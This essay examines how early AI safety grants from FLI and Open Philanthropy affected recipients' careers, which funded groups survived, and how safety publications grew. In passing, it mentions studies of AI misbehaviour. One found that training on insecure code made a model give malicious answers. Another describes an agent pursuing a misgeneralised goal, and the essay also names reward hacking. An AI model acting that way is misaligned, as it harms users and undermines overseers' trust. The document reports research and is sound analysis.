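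Russell's case is similar, except that the grant visibly affected his students. He was already one of the best-known people in AI. The Future of Life Institute lists 19 talks and panels he gave between November 2015 and June 2016, including at Davos, CERN and a US intelligence research agency, but a research grant doesn't bring invitations like those. In spring 2016 he also taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" with Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan, months before Open Philanthropy funded a Berkeley centre of almost the same name. Dragan, who received a 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy, later became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

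Grace's project, AI Impacts, was a few months from running out of money before it received two grants in 2015. She wrote that the grants meant it was "no longer in urgent need of support". In 2016 she and her colleagues asked several hundred machine learning researchers when they expected AI to outperform people, and she has since repeated the survey with many more. Grace was already committed to the subject, but without a grant she might have had to take another job and run AI Impacts in the evenings. That kind of effect would not show up in a count of people who changed subject.

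### Recipients who changed direction

Long Ouyang led the FLI project on program synthesis, which aimed to have a computer work out what its user means. In his summary, he complained that existing systems were "truthful rather than helpful".

Seven years later Ouyang was first author of OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. The method was completely different, but the problem was still how to make a machine respond to what people mean. Christiano was also an author, so two of FLI's 37 recipients worked on one of the most influential papers in the field. Ouyang came from psychology and had not been known for work on AI safety, so he is the kind of person the grant might have drawn into the field.

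The small 2015 grant may still have had little to do with the 2022 paper. OpenAI had its own reasons to hire people who understood language and inference, and Ouyang was interested in how listeners work out a speaker's intentions. He could have joined OpenAI and done the same work without the grant. Only he could say whether being part of a safety programme affected his decision to join or what he chose to work on there.

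Ramana Kumar led the project on agents that prove their own changes safe when he was a specialist in proof-checking software at Cambridge. He later joined DeepMind and worked on the safety of systems that learn from data. In 2022 he co-wrote a paper on goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent learned to follow a partner that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent still followed, even though it lost points.

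Kumar's career suggests that a funder can choose the right person even when the topic is wrong. If the aim is to build a field, whether the first project leads anywhere matters less than whether the researcher is still in the field when a better problem comes along. The 2017 reviewers, who had only eighteen months of results, therefore could not have judged his grant properly.

Vincent Conitzer seems to have moved partly into AI safety. He was a well-known game theorist at Duke University when FLI paid him to build a system that makes moral judgments, using both surveys of what people think is right and philosophical theories. In 2022 he moved to Carnegie Mellon to direct a laboratory on how AI systems can cooperate rather than come into conflict. That is close to his original subject, but he now applies it partly to the dangers of advanced AI. His change of direction is more likely to be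 real than that of most senior recipients, because he was free to drop the subject after his grant ended and had plenty of other work to return to.

Owain Evans is harder to classify. He was at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute by 2016, so he may have been as committed as Christiano. His FLI project dealt with methods that infer what people want from what they do. These methods wrongly assume that people choose well. Suppose a man on a diet walks home past a doughnut shop, gives in and buys a doughnut. A program that takes his choices at face value would infer that he wanted one all along, even though he would have taken another street if he had foreseen the temptation. Evans and his colleagues built models that allow for such inconsistency.

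Evans later turned to language models, and by 2025 he was running Truthful AI, a small research group in Berkeley. That year the group and its collaborators found that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Little of this work builds technically on the 2015 project, but Evans had stayed in the field long enough to study the systems it had been worried about.

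### Recipients who kept to other subjects

Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon had built robots that moved around the university's buildings on their own. With FLI's support, the group worked on getting the robots to explain what they had done, by turning the log of a robot's journey into sentences with as much detail as the listener wanted. This is safety research in the broad sense. In 2018 Veloso left to set up JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, where the work had much more to do with finance than with catastrophic risk.

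Stefano Ermon moved further from safety research. He proposed to develop methods for reasoning about uncertainty with guarantees, so that a self-driving car, for example, could rule out certain disastrous errors. His group at Stanford produced four of the 43 papers in FLI's list, on problems such as estimating how many solutions a set of logical constraints has, which he had been working on before the grant. He later helped invent a method behind modern image generators and co-founded Inception, a company that applies related methods to language models. This record does not make him a safety researcher, though his proposal accurately described what he meant to do.

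Percy Liang received money from both FLI and Open Philanthropy, and his work now covers too much of AI for a single label. His FLI proposal listed three reasons why AI systems fail outside the laboratory: they learn to match the outputs in their training data without learning the purpose behind them, they encounter conditions unlike those they trained on, and they can't detect when this has happened. He has since run a Stanford centre that tests language models for accuracy, bias and robustness, among other things. He also co-founded Together AI, which sells computing for training and running AI models.

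Rossi's FLI project was about building moral principles and safety constraints into groups of people and machines that make decisions together, and she has worked on similar questions ever since. By the time of FLI's 2016 report, she had joined IBM's research division, and she went on to become the company's global leader for AI ethics. She has contributed a lot to AI safety, though mostly in the broad sense of the term.

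Whether these four stayed in the field depends heavily on the definition. Under the broad definition, Rossi and Liang stayed, and Veloso stayed for several years. Under the narrow one, all four carried on with their own research, as one would expect of successful professors with a small extra grant.

### The students

A grant to a professor can matter more to the professor's students than to the professor. Russell told FLI that the core of his approach would be "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". His doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell was first author of the resulting paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2016.

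Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a flawed way to build a helpful machine, because a robot that watches its owner drink coffee every morning may conclude that coffee is good and want some for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot and the person play a game with a shared score that depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the person wants, and the person does best by showing it, even if this means acting differently from how they would act alone.

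Russell proposed a new line of work rather than relabelling existing research. His student Hadfield-Menell carried it out within about a year, and one of the main conferences published it. FLI can't take all the credit, because the work built on Russell's research from 2000 and he had other funding. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT in 2021 and set up a group on AI alignment. One of his students, Stephen Casper, led a much-cited 2023 survey of the weaknesses of RLHF. The donors had hoped for this pattern, which produced three academic generations in eight years.

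Most of the Berkeley centre's early doctoral students have also stayed in the field. Rohin Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, switched to AI safety after the centre opened, and then joined DeepMind, where he has helped lead the safety team. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR AI. It later commissioned the interviews in which he worried that the safety community had done harm. Daniel Filan, who took part in the same interviews, has for years hosted a podcast of long technical conversations with safety researchers.

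Open Philanthropy's money gave Shah and Gleave a supervisor. It did not give them the idea of working on AI safety, since both had been involved in effective altruism before they joined the centre. But a doctoral student in 2017 who wanted to work on AI safety and found no professor willing to take the subject seriously would probably have written a thesis about something else. Without the money, Shah might have finished his thesis on program synthesis and moved to DeepMind afterwards, a few years later and with less experience.

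A list from 2016 gives a less selective picture of the junior researchers, because whoever compiled it couldn't have known which of them would succeed. With support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops that summer for more than 50 people from 25 institutions. FLI lists 32 people from outside MIRI who took part in the four workshops.

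Several people on the list went on to work on AI safety. Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Nisan Stiennon, who came from Google, was first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on using RLHF to write better summaries. Tom Everitt and János Kramár joined DeepMind's safety researchers, and David Krueger, then a student at Mila, became a professor who works on AI risk. Filan, then a student from Australia, was also on the list. David Abel and Stefano Albrecht instead became known for research on reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems.

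The workshop series may have introduced people who later worked together, but it can't have been the reason they cared about controlling superintelligence. People who spend part of their summer at workshops on the subject are already interested in it, and Leike worked for one of the hosts.

Some of the people who did the funded work left. Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, was one of its most productive researchers in the first year of its FLI grant. One of her papers proposed that a machine pick at random from the better ways to reach a goal, instead of searching for the single best one, to make an extreme and harmful choice less likely. Her departure is easy to find because she later wrote about it. Other departures are harder to find because most people who lose interest in a subject don't announce it.

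### The origins of METR and Transluce

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four outside organisations that will assess its safety work from within the company: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Two of them are linked to an FLI grantee.

By its own early account, METR began as a project that Beth Barnes ran at Christiano's ARC, with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers. At that stage the group was considering whether to set safety standards for AI companies. In September 2023 it announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit and took its present name, according to METR. The group called this the end of its incubation period at ARC.

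Christiano's link to METR is real, but FLI's is faint. FLI's link runs from a small grant in 2015, through Christiano's four years at OpenAI, to the nonprofit he founded in 2021, which hosted a project that Barnes ran. Barnes had worked at OpenAI herself and might have found another host. The early donors may also have mattered through Karnofsky's role, since he had run Open Philanthropy when it made its first AI grants. If the donors of 2015 to 2017 contributed to METR, they probably did so more by bringing people together than by funding any project.

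Jacob Steinhardt has a more direct link to Transluce, which he co-founded in 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, to build open tools for understanding and testing AI systems. As a lead recipient, he received $88,050 in seed money for a summer programme that taught gifted high-school students about AI and about careers that do a lot of good. Seed money also supported his research as Liang's student, through Liang's FLI grant. Their joint paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2016, was about estimating, without labelled answers, how often a system makes mistakes on new data.

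Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley in 2019. He and the computer scientist Dawn Song supervised Dan Hendrycks's doctorate. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed. Liang, Steinhardt and Hendrycks form another line of three generations, and each has started an organisation.

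Steinhardt was clearly interested in AI safety before the grants, since he had proposed to teach teenagers about it. The grants let him work on it as part of an ordinary doctorate in machine learning under Liang, who was respected in the field. That may have helped him get a job at Berkeley, although a talented student of Liang's would have had good prospects with any topic.

None of the founders of Apollo Research or Goodfire led a project in the 2015 round. Both organisations started after ChatGPT came out, when there was much more money for safety research and more demand for outside testing.

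### Why the success stories flatter the grants

Roughly half of the field could be traced back to FLI, but a similar share could be traced to almost any other institution these researchers passed through. Berkeley trained Christiano, Hadfield-Menell, Shah, Gleave and Hendrycks. OpenAI employed Christiano, Ouyang, Leike and Barnes. Giving each institution full credit for everyone it funded, trained or employed would produce a total several times the size of the field.

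Some careers also appear under more than one grant. Russell and Liang had money from both FLI and Open Philanthropy, and Christiano did safety research at OpenAI while Open Philanthropy was funding it. Steinhardt's successes could be credited to his own FLI grant, to another researcher's FLI grant that supported him as a student, or to Open Philanthropy's later grant to a laboratory he belonged to. The credit would have to be divided among the grants, and no one knows in what proportions.

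Prior commitment causes a different error. Open Philanthropy thought the eight recipients from effective altruism would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the round, so even sceptics would expect a high share of them to be in AI safety eleven years later. The share who stayed among recipients like Ouyang, Kumar and Conitzer, who had other subjects to return to, could distinguish the two views. Three examples show that such people exist, but not how common they are.

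### Comparing winners with those who just missed

A better test would compare applicants ranked just above and just below the point where a funder's money ran out. The two groups should be much alike in talent and commitment, so if many more of the funded applicants still work on AI safety years later, the grant is the likely reason. Whoever classifies their careers shouldn't know who was funded, since they might look harder for signs of success in those who were.

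Researchers have compared narrow winners and narrow losers in larger grant programmes. Thijs Bol and colleagues studied a Dutch grant for young scientists and found that narrow winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as narrow losers. Yang Wang and colleagues studied American health researchers and found that narrow losers were more likely to leave the funding system, but those who stayed later published more highly cited papers than the narrow winners did. A grant can thus keep people in a field without making them better at their work, and keeping them may be what matters most in a field with only a few dozen members.

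FLI's selection process would suit such a comparison fairly well. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that its reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of about 300 applicants to submit full proposals. Of these roughly 75 finalists, 37 won grants and about 38 received nothing. These unfunded finalists are a much better comparison group than the weaker applicants FLI rejected earlier.

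Open Philanthropy's contribution funded about eight projects that would otherwise have narrowly missed out. Their leaders could be compared with those of the eight best proposals that still lost, which would be an even closer comparison within that group. There is also a partial record of ten proposals that Dario Amodei helped through the first stage. Four won, four lost, and Open Philanthropy's notes don't make clear whether the other two lost or withdrew.

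Comparing groups this small could reveal only a large effect. Suppose that half of the 37 winners and 30% of the 38 losing finalists now worked on AI safety. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The true difference would have to be around 30 percentage points to have a good chance of showing up clearly. With four people on each side, as among Amodei's proposals, even a 50-point difference could easily be luck.

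Losing finalists may also have found money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy began making its own AI grants soon after the round, and some of the same people may have applied. If it funded them, comparing them with the winners would understate the importance of FLI's grants, because both groups would have had seed funding. The researcher would need to ask each finalist what they did after the decision and who paid for it.

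Neither Open Philanthropy's 2017 review nor FLI's list of results includes such a comparison. Outsiders can't easily make one, since Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals. But FLI could write to its losing finalists, ask what they work on now, and publish only the totals.

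## Which funded groups survived

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford closed in 2024, but Jan Leike, whose career began there, stayed in the field. If most of FHI's people did too, the closure may have done the field little harm. But institutions also train students and pay for research that no company wants. If they all disappeared, the field might keep its experienced researchers for a few decades and have nobody to replace them. People therefore disagree about whether a field can survive the loss of its first institutions.

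The table sorts seven groups that received seed funding into those that still do the kind of work the donors paid for, those that now have another purpose, and those that have closed. It separates the first two because a group can still exist after it has stopped working on AI safety.

| Group | Fate | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | Same kind of work | About 18 technical FTE in 2025 |
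| AI Impacts | Same kind of work | About 3 staff in 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Same kind of work | Part of an institute of 53 people |
| Mila, Montreal | Same kind of work, as a small part of a large institute | Safety staff not counted separately |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Another purpose | About 7 in communications, plus a governance team |
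| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Another purpose | About 8 course developers, all part-time |
| FHI, Oxford | Closed in April 2024 | About 40 staff at its peak |

Seven groups are too few to show whether one closure in about ten years is a good record. If they all had the same chance of closing, one closure would be consistent with a chance anywhere between 1% and 58%. A fair comparison would be with other small research centres that started on private grants, including those that failed early, which a list of existing centres leaves out.

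### Why FHI closed

FHI did not close for lack of money. Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in its early years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Nick Bostrom, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. FHI's researchers then won $1.8 million in the 2015 FLI round. The University of Oxford announced that the largest of those awards would make FHI the world's biggest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

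Open Philanthropy followed its 2017 grant with £13.3 million in 2018. FHI's main backers before 2016 were Oxford's Martin School, the reinsurance company Amlin and a few private donors, and together they had given it about a third of that amount. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and had run out of desk space.

FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. The freeze was especially damaging because FHI relied on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to only about 30% of the people it hired. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

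On its website, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blames "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty for its closure. For example, Sandberg says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. But he also blames FHI for not putting enough effort into university politics, misjudging how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and keeping its informal way of working after growing too big for it.

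Oxford has said much less. In a statement that a commenter quotes in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised FHI's research, but gave no reason. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue to work on the subject. The detailed accounts therefore come from FHI's side, and Sandberg admits that his is biased and incomplete. The faculty may have had good reasons that it preferred not to publish.

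FHI's closure shows that a generous donor can't protect a group from its host institution. Open Philanthropy had worried about organisations that depend on one funder. FHI depended just as heavily on one department, which could stop it from spending money it already had.

### What counts as a successor

FHI's clearest successor is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe started an AI governance programme at FHI in 2017, and it grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 the team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation. By 2025 it had roughly 40 staff, about as many as all of FHI at its peak.

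A successor provides continuity if a team takes its research programme with it, as GovAI did. The team left three years before FHI closed, so its members didn't have to find separate jobs and regroup later. A group that a former employee starts years later, on a different subject, is much weaker evidence of continuity. FHI takes a broader view on its website, crediting itself with inspiring a "vibrant ecosystem of organizations" and noting that AI companies and government agencies now study its old topics. But they might well have taken up those topics without FHI.

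CSER is hard to classify as a successor to FHI. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director in 2012, but FHI was growing at the time, and Sandberg describes the two as siblings. FAR AI is a similar case. Adam Gleave founded it after training at CHAI, and both groups still exist. New groups like these make a field bigger, but they don't show that its work can continue after a group closes.

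GovAI preserved only part of FHI. It studies how governments and companies should manage AI, and FHI's technical safety researchers did not stay together as a group. In 2018, FHI had also started scholarships for Oxford doctoral students and two-year posts for young researchers who wanted time to find a subject, because applicants for its jobs often had interests that were too narrow. GovAI's departure did not save these schemes, and the freeze drove away many of the junior researchers.

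### MIRI's turn to campaigning

MIRI has more money than ever, but it does little of the research that the seed grants supported. MIRI (2025) says that until about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build superintelligent AI safely. It now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. In 2025 its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list.

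About seven people, including the two authors, work on communications. A second team studies how countries could agree to stop developing superintelligence and check that others were complying, for example by monitoring AI chips. It has drafted an international agreement. By mid-2026 MIRI was also publishing policy memos, including a collection of Chinese statements supporting international cooperation on AI, and running a news channel called AI StopWatch.

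MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research, but its priorities have shifted toward outreach and governance. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. Most of the research money was for governance.

*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) reports that MIRI cut back its plans for alignment research while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022. MIRI chose to do this even though it could afford to continue. It had received so much money in 2020 and 2021 that it held no fundraiser for six years. FHI, by contrast, wanted to continue its research but could not.

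Andrew Critch estimated in 2020 that MIRI produced about half of the world's progress in agent foundations. If he was right, the damage to that research may be greater than anything the field lost at Oxford. No team the size of MIRI's has taken over the work. Donors who never had much faith in it may not mind. Part of Open Philanthropy's aim in 2016 was to make technical people care about the risks, and a bestselling book might do more to achieve that than theorems about agents.

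### CFAR's smaller revival

After its FLI training grant, CFAR received two grants of about $1 million each from Open Philanthropy for its workshops on reasoning. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the foundation was mainly interested in bringing people into effective altruism or strengthening their ties to it.

After about five years of near inactivity, CFAR returned with pilot workshops in November 2025 and January 2026. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, CFAR asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the Center", to avoid implying it was the only one. Davis_Kingsley and pregreene (2026) announced another workshop for the autumn in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*. Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR and now runs it, no longer tries to steer participants towards AI safety, and has said she would rather close CFAR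 than return to its old approach.

CFAR's income is now small. Manifund's *CFAR 2025/6 Fundraiser* lists $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor in 2025, and the appeal fell short of its goal. In it, CFAR's staff say the early workshops led many people to move to the San Francisco area and work on AI safety. If so, the grants may have had their main effect before CFAR became less active. But this is CFAR's own account, written to raise money, and some of those people would have gone into AI safety without a workshop.

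### The groups that kept to their subject

CHAI is the best example of a group that still does what its donors paid for. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) records that in the year to April 2023 CHAI's students published 32 papers, and four students finished their doctorates and went to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, FAR AI and another Berkeley laboratory. That year's research included a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs but would not fool a person. In June 2026 CHAI held its tenth annual workshop, to which it had planned to invite about 250 people. *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists topics ranging from guardrails for language models to assistance games, which grew out of the first grantees' work on machines that learn what people want.

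CHAI has lasted beyond its first five-year grant, but mainly because the same donor, Open Philanthropy, renewed it. The second grant committed $11,955,246 over another five years, more than twice the original sum. If it began when the first ended, it will run out around the end of 2026. CHAI also still depends heavily on its founder, Stuart Russell, and may find it harder to replace him than to replace a donor. Five of the seven research fellows listed in CHAI's *Our People* work with him, though some entries are years out of date.

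CHAI has found a way around some of the problems that led to FHI's closure. Russell's assistant works at the centre but is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit outside the university. This lets donors pay for some kinds of help without a university department processing every appointment, but it would not stop Berkeley from closing CHAI.

AI Impacts has also kept to its subject, on a much smaller scale. Its 2015 grants paid for one part-time researcher, and ten years later it had about three staff. A group this small can run on modest donations, but it might not survive if one or two people left.

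Mila's survival is weak evidence of the grants' effect, because the institute was already large and well known when Open Philanthropy began to fund its safety work. Whether safety research continued there matters more. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a separate nonprofit that tries to design safe AI systems and had about ten technical staff that year. David Krueger, a student at Mila in the seed-funding years, has returned to Montreal as a professor and works on the risks of advanced AI. Both are encouraging signs, but Bengio turned fully to safety only after ChatGPT came out, so the grant may have had little to do with LawZero.

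### Two centres at Cambridge

CSER, which shared FLI's largest award with FHI, has had a very different relationship with its university. In November 2023, around the time Oxford decided to let FHI's last contracts lapse, Cambridge placed CSER and two other centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's *People* page lists 53 people. CSER studies several kinds of catastrophe, so only some of its work is on AI.

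FLI was still funding part of CSER long after the seed grants. It recommended a further $1 million, and its support funded a five-year post for a new director, Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023. According to the grant summary in the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, CSER could not have recruited a director without this money. By May 2026 the director was Sonja Amadae, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*. CSER has therefore survived changes of leadership, which CHAI has not yet faced, but it had help from one of its first donors.

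The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), in the same institute, started without seed funding. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced its grant five months after FLI chose its winners. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity with no connection to effective altruism, gave it about twice as much as FLI's entire round. This supports the view that someone else would have paid for some kind of field. But Bostrom and Russell led two of CFI's four branches, so people from the small community the seed donors were funding helped to shape it.

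CFI's research is also broader than the seed donors wanted, covering ethics and the humanities as well as safety. One Cambridge researcher guessed in 2025 that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very powerful AI. If most of the field's money had come from funders like Leverhulme, the field might be as large as it is now but have fewer people working on how to control very powerful AI.

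### Who pays now

In its October 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, still supplied "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety. It estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change as they gave to AI safety. Climate giving was $9 billion to $15 billion a year, which implies that AI safety received roughly $450 million to $750 million in 2024. The field has far more money than in 2017 but still depends on one large donor.

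Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits the foundation to half of its budget and other donors give $1 million, the foundation can give at most $1 million. Every extra dollar from elsewhere allows the foundation to add another, so new donors have twice the effect they otherwise would. The rule protects a group's reputation and some of its freedom to disagree. But a group that gets half its income from one foundation would still have to dismiss many of its staff if that foundation stopped funding it.

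MIRI still depends heavily on one fortune, though it also raises money from other donors. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, or 61% of the $16.3 million total. His fortune also paid for MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI therefore relied on that fortune at least as much in this round as it had nine years earlier.

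However, MIRI could manage for some time without Moskovitz's money. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve before counting any of these gifts. Donations from everyone except Moskovitz would have raised that to $16.3 million, about two years' spending. MIRI also attracted 195 new donors, and Blake Borgeson, who gave it $300,000 in 2016, was again among the larger donors.

FAR AI raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, over five times CHAI's founding grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the main supporters. Of these four, only Schmidt Sciences clearly brings in money that doesn't come from the early donors. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and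 Coefficient Giving also funds the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 other individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. Having several donors helps groups if one donor loses interest or goes bankrupt. It helps less when Coefficient Giving dislikes a group's ideas, because its advice may lead the other donors to turn the group down too. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it has blind spots, and was glad that a smaller independent fund had been paying for technical research before Coefficient Giving increased its own spending.

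Governments have so far given these groups little funding. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, six years after it opened, with money from the US National Science Foundation. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a CSER post on a programme funded by the government body UK Research and Innovation. The job is to help civil servants and the public find academic research. Such money can help a centre keep its staff, but they may have to spend their time on other work, as FHI's staff did in its early years.

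Companies have also been a minor source of funding. The insurer Amlin supplied about a fifth of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016, for research on the risks that arise when insurers all rely on the same catastrophe models. AI companies could easily replace the early donors, but groups that depended on these companies would find it harder to criticise them.

### Signs of independence

None of the seven groups has clearly kept most of its researchers working on the same subject three years after losing the largest of its first donors. A group that did so would be the best evidence that the field can do without those donors. MIRI has the reserves to attempt this, but it no longer does much of the original research.

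Groups could also publish their income by original source, so that a grant Coefficient Giving makes through another organisation would count as Coefficient Giving's. If no single donor supplied more than, say, a quarter of most large groups' income, the field could probably survive the loss of any one donor.

University posts may already be more secure than the centres. Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley would keep their jobs as professors even if every safety donor left. They would have trouble paying for students and computing, but they could apply for the same government grants as other computer scientists and keep teaching AI safety.

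Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, dates CFI's opening to October 2016, so its ten years of core funding should now be over. CHAI's second grant is probably about to run out too. If Cambridge, Berkeley or a government starts paying the core staff, these centres will have become ordinary parts of academic life. If Coefficient Giving renews CHAI's grant for another five years, CHAI will be funded until about 2031, but nobody will know whether it could have survived without the grant.

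## Growth in publications and researchers, and who paid for it

Safety research has grown quickly by every published count, but people disagree about whether grants or advances in AI drove the growth. Annual totals alone can't show which, because both funding and a surprising new chatbot can lead to many more papers. It helps to know when the growth happened, who wrote and paid for the papers, and how a neighbouring field did without the same donors.

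### Five counts of papers

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, ranging from fairness and privacy to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic. They found that the number of papers rose markedly from 2015, with most of the increase in work on explaining what AI systems do.

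Juric and colleagues counted a broad range of papers. Fuzzy systems appear 929 times among the papers' keywords and genetic algorithms 738 times, both older techniques with little connection to what the seed donors feared. They also did not adjust for the growth of AI research as a whole, and almost any AI topic would have shown some rise in those years.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a model to identify AI safety papers in a collection of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety papers between 2017 and 2022, with growth of 315%, so the last year had about four times as many as the first. For 2018 to 2023, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 papers and growth of 312%, with an especially big jump in 2023. Safety papers made up about 2% of all AI research in both periods.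 Under ETO's definition, which it calls "very broad", safety research seems to have grown largely in step with the rest of AI research.

ETO's newest figures cover 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations wrote or co-wrote 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones. ETO's earlier percentages imply about 13,500 American articles between 2018 and 2023, and the newer count should be higher, because American output was growing. ETO has probably changed its data or its method, so comparisons within one edition are safer than those between editions.

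Two later counts define the field much more narrowly, as work on the dangers of highly capable systems. In 2026 one team used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Silva and Oduro used a similar method on ten conferences on machine learning, language and ethics. They then used a model to recheck the candidates and dropped those in which safety was a side issue.

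The table shows these two counts alongside a count of preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The preprint count comes from *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) and is based on a search for phrases specific to safety.

| Year | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Ten conferences | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3% of accepted papers) | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) | – |
| 2021 | 31 (0.7%) | 126 in 2021 and 2022 together | 351 |
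| 2022 | 48 (1.0%) | See 2021 | 427 |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) | 890 |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 3,813 |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), before NeurIPS | – | – |

### Why the totals differ

ETO's total is more than twenty times that of Silva and Oduro, partly because it covers far more than ten conferences. But teams that use different definitions can also classify the same papers very differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety. Silva and Oduro agreed with that label for only about 27% of them. They classed 31% as reliability research, such as making an ordinary image classifier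 cope with noise, and 32% as general machine learning with no safety purpose.

The two teams agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. "Safety" is a looser term than "ethics", and the field can look huge or tiny depending on which reasonable definition is used.

The two narrow counts give almost the same shares from 2023 to 2025, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both teams used DeepSeek models to sort papers into nearly identical categories, so they may have made the same mistakes. Silva and Oduro checked their work with a Google model, which agreed with their results 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. Errors on that scale could noticeably shift the totals, but they could not produce a 38-fold rise by themselves.

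### When the growth came

The grants came too late to have started the rise that Juric and colleagues found from 2015. FLI chose the grant winners in mid-2015, and AI Impacts assumed they spent none of the money before 2016.

The discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail, explains the timing of growth in robustness research better than the seed funding does. In one demonstration, changes too small for a person to see made a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) grouped papers by which other papers they cited. Its three groups on robustness contained almost no papers from before 2014, grew slowly from 2015, and grew rapidly from around 2017. The two most cited papers, from 2014 and 2015, introduced adversarial examples and came out before FLI had funded anyone.

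The take-off in 2017 coincided with Open Philanthropy's grant to Percy Liang, whose plans included defences against such inputs. But the three groups contain over 6,000 papers, far more than a few extra students at Stanford could have inspired. In interpretability, the European Union came a close second to the United States, and Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have been one reason.

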